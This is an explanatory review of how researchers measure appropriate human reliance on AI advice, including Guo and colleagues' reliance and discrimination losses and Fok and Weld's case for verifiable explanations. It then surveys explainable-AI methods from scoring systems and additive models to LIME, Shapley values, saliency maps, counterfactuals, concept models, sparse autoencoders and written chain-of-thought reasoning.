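Suppose the AI was right in 60 of the analyst's 100 disagreements with it. Because there were only two options, her first answer was right in the other 40. She followed the AI in 45 of the 60 cases where it was right and kept her own answer in 20 of the 40 where it was wrong. Her relative AI reliance is therefore 45/60, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 20/40, or 0.50. She usually accepts correct advice that contradicts her first answer, but she also accepts half of the wrong advice that does.

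Experimenters have to report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because a change that improves one may worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw explanations based on input features. They also had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation.

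The overall rate of appropriate reliance combines accepting the AI's advice when it is right and correcting it when it is wrong. If an AI is usually right, people can raise this rate simply by accepting more of its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

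Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both require people to give an answer before they see the AI's advice. People did this in at least some conditions in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert may not have formed an opinion about the patient beforehand, and the hospital's records will usually not contain one. The measures are therefore much easier to use in an experiment than in a working hospital or control room.

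### Judging the outcome or the strategy

Both measures judge a decision by its outcome, so they can count a sensible choice as over-reliance. Fok and Weld (2023) call this outcome-graded reliance in *In Search of Verifiability*. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than they are. Applying that standard requires knowing how likely the person and the AI each are to be right.

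They also point out that good reliance does not guarantee good results. Suppose Avery can classify 80% of images correctly alone and Blake 50%. Both use an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them recognise every correct answer. They accept those answers and classify the remaining images themselves. Avery gets 82% right (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) and Blake gets 55% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50), although they rely on the AI equally well.

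### Comparing people with an ideal decision maker

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn the idea of grading a person's strategy into a calculation. They assume that the person forms an answer before consulting the AI. They compare the person with an ideal decision maker who sees the case and both answers, and must choose one of the two. The ideal decision maker does not know the correct answer, but does know how likely each answer is to be right given everything visible in the case.

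To apply this to the analyst, suppose that 50 of the 100 disputed images are clear and 50 are blurred. The AI is right on 45 of the clear images and 15 of the blurred ones. If each correct answer earns one point, the framework gives these values:

| Quantity | Definition | Analyst's value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level, γ | Share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer | 0.65 |
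| Rational baseline, R₀ | Best expected score from always following the AI or always following the human | 60 |
| Rational benchmark, R | Best expected score from choosing case by case | 80 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark, Rₘ | Best expected score at the person's actual reliance level | 74 |
| Behavioural performance, B | The person's actual score | 65 |

1. The baseline is 60 because always following the AI gets 60 right and always following the analyst's first answer gets 40.
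2. The ideal decision maker follows the AI on clear images, where it gets 45 right, and the analyst on blurred ones, where she gets 35 right. That makes the benchmark 80. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 50 cases out of 100, or 0.50. The analyst's level is 0.65, so she over-relies.
3. The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score open to someone who takes the AI's answer 65 times. Such a person would accept it on all 50 clear images and 15 of the blurred ones. The expected score is 45 on the clear images, 4.5 on the 15 blurred images where the person follows the AI (30% of 15), and 24.5 on the other 35 (70% of 35), which adds up to 74.
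4. The analyst scores 65, made up of the 45 cases where she followed correct advice and the 20 where she rejected wrong advice.

Guo and colleagues then divide the gap between the benchmark and the person's score into two parts. They express each part as a fraction of R − R₀, the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources instead of always using the better one. In this example, R − R₀ is 20 points.

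Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀) = (80 − 74) / 20 = 0.30

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀) = (74 − 65) / 20 = 0.45

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases. The two add up to 0.75, so the analyst achieved only a quarter of the possible gain. She still chose better than chance, since accepting the AI's answer in 65 randomly picked cases would have given an expected score of 53.

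The two losses call for different remedies. Telling the analyst that the AI is right in only half of the cases where they disagree might reduce the reliance loss. To reduce the discrimination loss, she has to get better at recognising those cases, and a well-calibrated confidence score beside each image might help.

The example also shows why a score of 1 on both of Schemmer's measures is an unrealistic target. Even the ideal decision maker accepts wrong advice on 5 clear images and rejects correct advice on 15 blurred ones, because nothing visible in those images shows whether the AI is right. The ideal relative AI reliance is therefore 45/60, or 0.75, the same as the analyst's. The ideal relative self-reliance is 35/40, or 0.875, compared with the analyst's 0.50.

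Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate, even without perfect scores, if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. The analyst meets this standard because she and the AI score 65 together, compared with 60 and 40 separately, although by the standard of Guo and colleagues she misses most of the available gain.

Campagner and colleagues object that Guo's definition of appropriate reliance covers accepting the AI's advice when it is right, but not rejecting it when it is wrong. This is a fair criticism of the reliance level alone, but not of the full framework, which also measures discrimination loss. An analyst who followed the AI on all the blurred images and none of the clear ones would have exactly the appropriate reliance level, 0.50, and get only 20 cases right. Her reliance loss would be zero, but her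 discrimination loss would be (80 − 20)/20, or 3.

### Costs and estimates

The scores can count some errors as worse than others. Suppose that in all 100 disagreements the AI reported a launcher and the analyst did not. A false report may lead to a strike on civilians, so her commanders count it as 10 units of loss and a missed launcher as 1. Following the AI on the 50 clear images would produce 5 false reports, a loss of 50 units, while rejecting its advice would miss 45 launchers, a loss of 45. The ideal decision maker would now reject the AI's advice even on clear images, and the appropriate reliance level would fall from 0.50 to zero. The analyst's choices would produce a loss of 215 units, compared with 60 if she had ignored the AI in every disagreement. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would still be 0.75 and 0.50, because they do not depend on how errors are weighted.

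With these costs, the baseline and the benchmark are equal, so combining the two sources case by case cannot improve on always keeping the analyst's first answer. R − R₀ is then zero, and the two losses are undefined. When R − R₀ is very small, even a minor mistake produces a large loss score, so the raw costs are easier to interpret.

The benchmark is also hard to estimate in real experiments. Each photograph or document is different, so researchers cannot look up how often the AI was right on that particular one. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by assuming the ideal decision maker could have known each recorded outcome. This hindsight can make people's discrimination look worse than it was. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, work out the best choice for each group and test those choices on other data. They used the upper limit for their main results, but report that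 the lower limit led to the same conclusions.

The researchers applied the method to earlier experiments. One used questions from a law school admission test, and the team that ran it had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The new analysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from their answers, so no explanation could have made people and AI together much better than the AI alone.

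### Can an explanation add information?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation of a model's output would not help an ideal reasoner reduce discrimination loss. The reasoner sees the case x and the model's output ŷ, and knows how they relate to the truth. The explanation z, such as a heat map showing which parts of an image mattered, is computed from x and ŷ.

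- Any rule for deciding from x, ŷ and z can also work from x and ŷ alone, because z depends only on them. Having z therefore cannot raise the best expected score.
- A reasoner who has z can ignore it, so having it cannot lower the best score either.

The best score is therefore the same with and without the explanation. This follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s, which implies that processing a signal cannot add information to it.

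The same argument implies that an ideal reasoner who can see everything the model saw gains nothing from the model's output either. People may still benefit from explanations and AI advice, but any benefit must come from limits on what they can see or work out.

One such limit is that the proof assumes the reasoner sees the whole case. If a sepsis model uses 150 variables and the nurse sees only an alert, she may learn something new from an explanation that mentions an abnormal blood test.

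A user who has all the data may still lack the time or skill to use it. In a 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues describe "misinformed" agents, who extract only part of the information in the data. An explanation helps these agents if they can see how it relates to the truth more easily than they can see how the raw data do. The paper also describes "misoptimizing" agents, who have accurate beliefs but do not reliably choose the best action.

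One recommendation is to check how much an explanation could improve people's decisions before testing it on them. Researchers first calculate how much an ideal reasoner could gain from the case data, and then how much of that gain people already achieve without the explanation. The explanation can add at most the difference. In two earlier experiments on judging the tone of product reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, and they changed accuracy by at most two percentage points.

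People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own, so they had more room to improve. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by about 10 points, while highlighting random words raised it by about 7. This suggests that much of the benefit came from people accepting more advice from an accurate AI, regardless of which words were highlighted.

### When an explanation makes advice easier to check

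Fok and Weld argue, more specifically, that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the user verify the advice. Their main example is an AI that reports whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the user has to either believe the answer or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the route, the user can follow the line in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Many mathematical problems are similar, in that a solution is hard to find but easy to check.

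Suppose an engineer needs 10 minutes to find a safe switching plan herself, and 70% of the plans an AI recommends are safe. If she can check a plan in one minute, and finds her own when the plan is unsafe, she takes 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 minutes on average. If the check takes 8 minutes, the average is 11, and she would do better to start from scratch. In general, a check that never misses an error saves time if it takes less than the time needed to solve the problem unaided multiplied by the probability that the advice is right, which here is 7 minutes.

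The explanation also has to fit the question. A route drawn to an exit proves that a maze has one, but a route that hits a wall does not prove that it has none. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one of them is not enough to answer it, and Fok and Weld expect that users would need to see the shortest routes to all three. Similarly, the engineer can calculate whether a recommended plan overloads a line, but that calculation does not show whether a better plan exists.

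Feature attributions rarely allow this kind of check. If an attribution shows that a high heart rate contributed to a sepsis alert, the nurse still does not know whether the patient has sepsis. Fok and Weld describe two ways such explanations mislead. The AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which reassures the user, or a bad reason for a correct answer, which leads the user to reject it or solve the problem from scratch. An attribution helps most when it reveals an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lungs.

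For decisions about individual cases, they consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. A drawn route is equally easy to check whether or not it reflects how the AI reached its answer. They accept that a developer looking for faults has other needs.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments as evidence. In all five where the explanation made the advice easy to check, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did equally well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five results with easily checked explanations, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as easy to check after the results were known.

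Guo and colleagues dispute that explanations have to be verifiable. They argue that information can help people decide when to use their own knowledge, for example by showing that the model is unreliable, even if it doesn't confirm any individual answer. Their earlier analysis of the hotel review experiment gives this some support, because participants who were told the AI's overall accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than those who saw heat maps, although people cannot use an accuracy figure to verify a particular answer. Making advice easy to check therefore seems to be one good way for an explanation to help, but probably not the only one.

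### Decisions without a settled right answer

All of these measures require someone to establish which answer was right. For this reason, Benk and Sokol objected in October 2026 that trust calibration suits only decisions with a correct answer and settled options and goals, which decision theorists call small-world problems.

In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The measures in this section would record correct advice and appropriate reliance. But path length was only one thing that mattered, and the hiker might have done better to turn back, wait or call someone with more experience.

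Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels of decision. A hiker, for example, has to work out which goals and alternatives to consider, decide how to choose between them, and then choose a path. Following an AI's recommendation is a form of delegation, which is only one of several ways to choose. Trust calibration concerns whether that delegation is warranted, but it does not help the hiker recognise that shelter matters more than speed.

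They apply the objection to the Guo framework, which assumes known payoffs and an optimal benchmark. They argue that the framework works only when the decision problem is already settled. The drone example supports this view. Counting a false report as ten times as bad as a missed launcher changed the appropriate reliance level from 0.50 to zero. The commanders had to choose that ratio because no reliance data could have supplied it. Once they have chosen it, the framework can still measure how well the analyst uses the AI to identify launchers.

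They would judge larger decisions by the process, including how well the decision maker set out the problem and whether the strategy was suitable. They admit this is difficult, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury, even if the reasoning was sound. They do not propose a numerical measure to replace the ones they criticise.

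## How explanation methods work

The information an operator can get from an explanation depends on how the method produces it. Local explanations cover a single output, such as one sepsis alert, while global explanations describe the whole model. McDermid and colleagues also distinguish model-agnostic methods, which work on any type of model, from model-specific ones. Model-agnostic methods need only inputs and outputs, according to *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI website. A hospital can therefore apply them to a vendor's secret model if the vendor lets it run the model often enough.

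Other methods need access to the inside of a neural network. Some use its activations, the numbers that its units pass on while processing a particular input. Others use its weights to calculate gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes.

Users may also have different questions: why the model gave an output, why it did not give another, what it would do if an input changed, or how to get a different result. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) matches these questions to types of explanation. In its scheme, scores for the importance of each input address only the first question.

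| Family | What a user can learn from it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models | How the whole model reaches its outputs | The model itself |
| LIME | Which inputs affect the output near this case | Outputs only |
| Shapley values | How much each input added to the output | Outputs only, though knowing the model's structure saves time |
| Saliency maps and integrated gradients | Which pixels or words affected the output | Gradients |
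| Counterfactuals | What change would alter the output | Outputs only, though gradients speed up the search |
| Prototypes and similar cases | Which known cases this one resembles | Training cases, and usually activations |
| Concept-based models | Which human concepts contributed | Control of training, or activations and gradients |
| Features and circuits | What a network represents and computes internally | Weights and activations |
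| Written reasoning | Which steps a language model wrote down | Outputs only |

### Scoring systems and additive models

A scoring system is a short list of items, each worth a whole number of points. Doctors have devised hundreds of them by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that an algorithm produced from data. It predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. Its five items include one point for at least two prior arrests, one point for being aged 18 to 24 at release, and minus one point for being 40 or older. The total gives the risk:

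risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no points from the other items scores 2, which gives a risk of 73%. At age 30, the same person would score 1, which gives a risk of 50%. Anyone with the list can check the result or see what the list leaves out.

The RiskSLIM algorithm searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty for each item used. A larger penalty gives a shorter list. The search is hard because 50 candidate items allow 21^50 combinations of points, about 10^66, but RiskSLIM can solve problems with a moderate number of variables in a few minutes. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model is quicker but tends to give less accurate scores.

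Whole numbers let clinicians add up a score in their heads at the bedside, which *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (2025) treats as a critical requirement. Its method jointly chooses the points and the cut-offs between risk categories such as low, medium and high. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models to propose the rules. Clinicians receive a transparent score even though the language model may be opaque.

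A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the points with curves:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each curve f shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the score across its whole range. A fixed formula then turns the score into a probability. A reader can examine each curve separately because the effect of age on the score does not depend on the other inputs. If some inputs interact, developers can add terms for selected pairs and display each as a heat map. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular version, builds its curves from many small decision trees.

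### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

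Another method in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that lowered these patients' risk.

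The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma.

Caruana and colleagues later trained additive models on 14,199 patients from the same project, using 46 inputs per patient. The version with pair terms had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests (large collections of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. It also linked asthma to lower risk, but this time the pattern appeared as a graph that doctors could delete or redraw. In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared suspiciously protective. The heart-rate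 graph showed that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

Testing would not have exposed the asthma rule, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Finding the rule required an interpretable model and someone reading it who knew that asthma is dangerous. Correcting it also required medical judgement, because the data contained little evidence about how asthmatic patients fare without intensive care.

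### Should high-stakes decisions use only interpretable models?

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A separate explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. Users of an interpretable model can also see which factors it leaves out. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

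Complicated models also create more opportunities for error. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior arrests had similar error rates to COMPAS. This is good evidence against buying COMPAS but weak evidence about neural networks, since by Rudin's own account COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret.

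The US defence research agency DARPA illustrated its 2016 call for explainable AI research with a chart in which accuracy fell as models became easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data, and calls the general trade-off a myth. In a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and correcting the data brought larger gains, because the team found mistakes in records that went back to the 1890s.

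Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well. The larger and more varied this group, called the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. It is therefore worth looking for one, although it may not exist.

One of Rudin's policy proposals would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes uses if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of opaque models to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

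The claim about accuracy was always strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, and newer models have weakened it even there. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on 51 datasets using Elo ratings. The best EBM scored 1,254, ahead of random forests at 1,173 but behind CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, at 1,400. The top method, Kumo-Tabular, scored 1,957. It is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that learns from many tables in advance and can then make predictions on a new one. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead implies winning about 91% of comparisons. By the same formula, the EBM should lose to CatBoost about 70% of the time and to Kumo-Tabular about 98% of the time.

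Elo ratings show how often a method wins, but not by how much. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 21% lower than the EBM's, 17% lower than CatBoost's and 4% lower than Kumo-Tabular's. This implies that choosing CatBoost over the EBM would reduce error by roughly 5%, and choosing Kumo-Tabular would reduce it by roughly 17%. A hospital might give up a 5% reduction in error for the chance to find another asthma rule. A 17% reduction is harder to give up, although a leaderboard cannot show how much of the extra accuracy comes from patterns that would be dangerous to act on.

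Additive models do relatively well on small datasets, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), and many hospitals have only small ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities. No method was reliably best at sorting cases into two classes. Methods that force a model to be small took much longer to train.

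Interpretable models are harder to build for images and text. A single pixel has no fixed meaning, so a short list of weighted pixels would not explain a prediction. Rudin accepts this and recommends networks that compare parts of an image with known examples. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) goes further and claims that interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer vision benchmarks. Networks that compare image parts are interpretable in a weaker sense than a scoring system, because a user can follow the final comparison but not the layers that turn pixels into the features being compared.

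### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). LIME explains a single prediction by approximating the opaque model with a simple one that only has to be accurate for similar inputs. For a sepsis alert, those inputs would be variations on the patient's data.

1. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, with slightly different heart rates, temperatures and so on.
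2. It runs the opaque model on every copy and records the predicted risk.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original record.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to these predictions.
5. It presents the inputs with the largest weights as the explanation.

The result describes how sensitive the prediction is to changes around that patient's values. Suppose predicted risk rises by one percentage point for each extra heartbeat per minute between 100 and 130, and is flat outside that range. At a heart rate of 115, LIME estimates an effect of about one point per beat. At 150, it estimates almost no effect if the altered copies stay close to the original, even though the fast heartbeat has added 30 points to the patient's predicted risk.

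For text, LIME removes words instead of changing measurements. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a model that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on a quirk of the dataset that made the task much easier than it would be in reality. A developer can use LIME to look for similar shortcuts in a hospital's model.

LIME may need thousands of model runs for each explanation. These take little compute for a small sepsis model, but a lot for a language model with billions of parameters. LIME also generates the altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in the results.

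### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a method whose feature contributions add up to the prediction, which LIME's weights need not do. SHAP calculates these contributions as Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% for a patient with neither of two factors, 30% with factor A alone, 20% with factor B alone and 60% with both. To explain the 60%, the method adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in predicted risk from each.

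| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 points | 60 − 30 = 30 points |
| B first, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 points | 20 − 10 = 10 points |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

A's contribution of 30 points and B's of 20 add up to the 50-point rise from 10% to 60%. Alone, A adds 20 points and B adds 10. The other 20 points arise only when both are present, and the method splits them equally.

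These values do not show what would happen if a factor were absent. Without A, this patient's predicted risk would fall from 60% to 20%, a drop of 40 points rather than 30. The values also do not show the interaction between A and B, because a model in which A always added 30 points and B always added 20 would produce the same explanation.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing a prediction among the inputs has three properties. The contributions add up to the prediction, an absent input receives zero, and an input's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination. For an additive model without pair terms, an input's Shapley value is the height of its curve, measured from the average.

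The exact calculation soon becomes impossible as inputs are added, since n inputs form 2^n combinations. Twenty inputs give about a million, and the 150 variables of a system like COMPOSER give more than 10^45. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes two shortcuts. Kernel SHAP needs only the model's outputs. It tests a sample of combinations and fits a weighted sum to the results, as LIME does. Tree SHAP is designed for models made of decision trees and uses their structure to save time.

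Most models cannot accept a blank heart rate, so someone also has to decide what "absent" means. The software usually fills the gap with values from other patients, so the explanation depends on who those patients are. A heart rate of 110 may add a lot to the predicted risk compared with healthy visitors but very little compared with intensive care patients. Filling in each value separately can also create impossible patients, such as a pregnant 90-year-old, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model responds to them.

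### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

A saliency map shows which pixels would most affect a network's output if they changed slightly. The software calculates the gradient of a score, such as the score for pneumonia, with respect to every pixel and displays the largest values as bright spots. This requires a single backward pass through the network, so a map takes little more computation than a prediction. Anyone with the model's weights can produce one, but a hospital that uses the model only through a vendor's online service normally cannot.

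Grad-CAM produces smoother maps from the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer contains a set of coarse grids, each recording where the network detected a particular pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly it affects the chosen output, adds the grids together, keeps only the positive values and stretches the result over the original image.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM was the most common method, with 20 of the 101 recorded uses, while SHAP had nine and LIME had six. In one of the studies, a hospital emergency department gave 45 physicians live predictions with Grad-CAM maps.

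A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network is sensitive to, but not how it uses the information there. In an example from Rudin, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost identical. Similarly, when a map highlights part of a vehicle in a drone image, an officer cannot tell from the map whether the network has detected a missile tube or a ladder.

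Gradients can also misstate how much an input has contributed. If factors A and B from the Shapley example can vary gradually from 0 to 1, a formula that matches all four predictions is:

risk = 10 + 20a + 10b + 20ab

When both factors are fully present, the gradient is 40 for A and 30 for B. These add up to 70, although the risk has risen by only 50 points. Integrated gradients corrects this by starting from a baseline with neither factor and increasing both together. Along the way the gradient for A rises steadily from 20 to 40, with an average of 30, and the gradient for B rises from 10 to 30, with an average of 20. The method multiplies each average by how far the input has moved, which here is 1. In general, for an input x and a baseline x′:

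contribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for input i along the path from x′ to x

The contributions always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. They match the Shapley values in this example, but the two can differ in more complex models. The software approximates the average by calculating gradients at points along the path, so using 50 points takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain saliency map.

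The choice of baseline affects this result too. Many users start from a black image, so a black pixel receives no contribution because it has not changed. That is a poor choice for detecting a collapsed lung, which appears as a dark area on an X-ray.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would alter the output. Rudin's example is a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The software looks for the altered input x′ that is closest to the original x and produces a different decision:

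minimise distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

A counterfactual method can search by running the model repeatedly, or find a counterfactual faster by following gradients. Either way, checking the result takes a single run. In the two-factor example, suppose the hospital admits patients whose risk is above 50%. Removing A would lower the risk to 20% and removing B would lower it to 30%, so each change is a valid counterfactual.

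Which changes count as small depends on how the software measures distance, for example whether it treats ten years of age as a larger change than ten heartbeats per minute. For a grid operator, a useful counterfactual might be that a switching plan would no longer be acceptable if demand rose by 50 megawatts. For X-rays, a generative model can edit the image until the diagnosis changes, and the doctor can compare the two versions. Ud Din and colleagues counted five uses of counterfactuals in their review.

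A counterfactual describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. For the pneumonia models, a counterfactual would have correctly shown that an asthmatic patient's predicted risk would be higher without asthma. Rudin adds that the smallest change may not be the easiest one for a particular person, and that the model cannot take account of circumstances missing from its data.

### Prototypes and similar cases

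Some models make predictions by comparing a new case with earlier ones, as doctors often do. The simplest finds the most similar past patients and predicts the outcome that most of them had. Kernel regression instead takes a weighted average of past outcomes, with larger weights for closer matches. If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two had sepsis, the predicted probability of sepsis is 80%. The calculation uses only these patients' outcomes and weights, so a doctor can look up each record. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) applies this idea to the type of model that now ranks highest for accuracy on tabular data.

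The network has to learn which parts of images look alike before it compares them, because comparing images pixel by pixel does not work well. The prototype networks that Rudin recommends do this in four steps.

1. During training, the network selects parts of training images as prototypes for each class, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow.
2. For a new image, it measures how closely each part resembles each prototype.
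3. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up for each class.
4. It chooses the class with the highest total and displays the prototypes that contributed most.

The network uses the displayed similarities to choose a class. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, but they were harder to train and need to be built this way from the start. Ud Din and colleagues found two studies of medical images that used such networks.

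For an existing network, a developer can retrieve the training images that produce activations most similar to those of a new image. Influence functions estimate how much the output would change if a particular example had been missing from the training data. Both methods need access to the training data, which may be confidential in medicine and secret in defence.

### Concept-based models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand and then uses them to predict the answer. A chest X-ray network might estimate whether the heart is enlarged and whether the lungs contain fluid, and combine the two in a weighted sum to predict heart failure. A doctor who sees that the network has wrongly detected fluid can correct that concept, and the model will recalculate the answer.

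Training such a model requires two sets of labels, one for reducing errors in the concepts and one for reducing errors in the final answer. Labelling is the main burden, because somebody has to mark the concepts on thousands of images. Ud Din and colleagues describe a concept-based system for pregnancy ultrasound that 46 clinicians tested at six hospitals.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) looks for concepts in an existing network. Suppose an assessor suspects that a pneumonia model responds to text printed on X-rays by portable scanners. The assessor collects images with and without the text and finds the direction in which the network's activations for the two sets differ. Gradients then show whether moving an image's activations further in that direction would raise its pneumonia score. TCAV reports the share of pneumonia images where this is the case. The result is global,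 but it covers only concepts that someone has thought to test.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built concepts into a language model, Steerling-8B. They used software to tag millions of documents, creating a library of more than 33,000 concepts, and then inserted a concept layer just before the part of the model that chooses the next word. Each possible word's score is the exact sum of contributions from known concepts and a remainder that the concepts do not cover. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

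The concept layer has 4% of the model's parameters. The model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In separate experiments with models of different sizes, the loss of accuracy from the concept layer did not grow with model size. These results address part of the objection about text, although the comparison did not include the leading models, which are much larger. The sum is also only partly readable, because some of each score comes from the remainder.

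### Features and circuits in language models

Most language models have no concept layer, so researchers look for concepts in their activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether a sentence mentions a drug. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but, as Madsen and colleagues note, the model may not be using it.

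Probes find only what researchers look for. A sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody specified in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. For activations h and feature strengths s, training minimises:

‖h − reconstruction from s‖² + λ × Σ|sⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second pushes most feature strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers then name each feature after reading the passages in which it is strongest. To test the name, they strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the model's output changes as expected.

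A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they affect one another and the output. Suppose a language model warns against combining two drugs. Researchers might find that the features for the two drugs activate a third feature for bleeding, which makes the warning more likely. If the circuit is real, suppressing the bleeding feature should weaken the warning.

This work is expensive because the autoencoder has to process activations from a large amount of text, and people or other models have to name thousands of features. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) proposes training a separate assistant model to read the activations. All these methods need the model's weights, so in practice only the developer and organisations that run a downloadable model themselves can use them. A hospital or armed force that uses a commercial model online would have to rely on the developer's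 analysis.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading the steps requires no special access, although some vendors show only a summary. Generating the extra text takes time and computing power. A doctor can check each step of a written diagnosis against the patient's notes, which is impossible with a heat map.

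A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer can therefore influence the answer, but an explanation requested afterwards cannot. Even the earlier reasoning may omit something that affected the answer, because the model also performs calculations in its activations that do not appear in the text.

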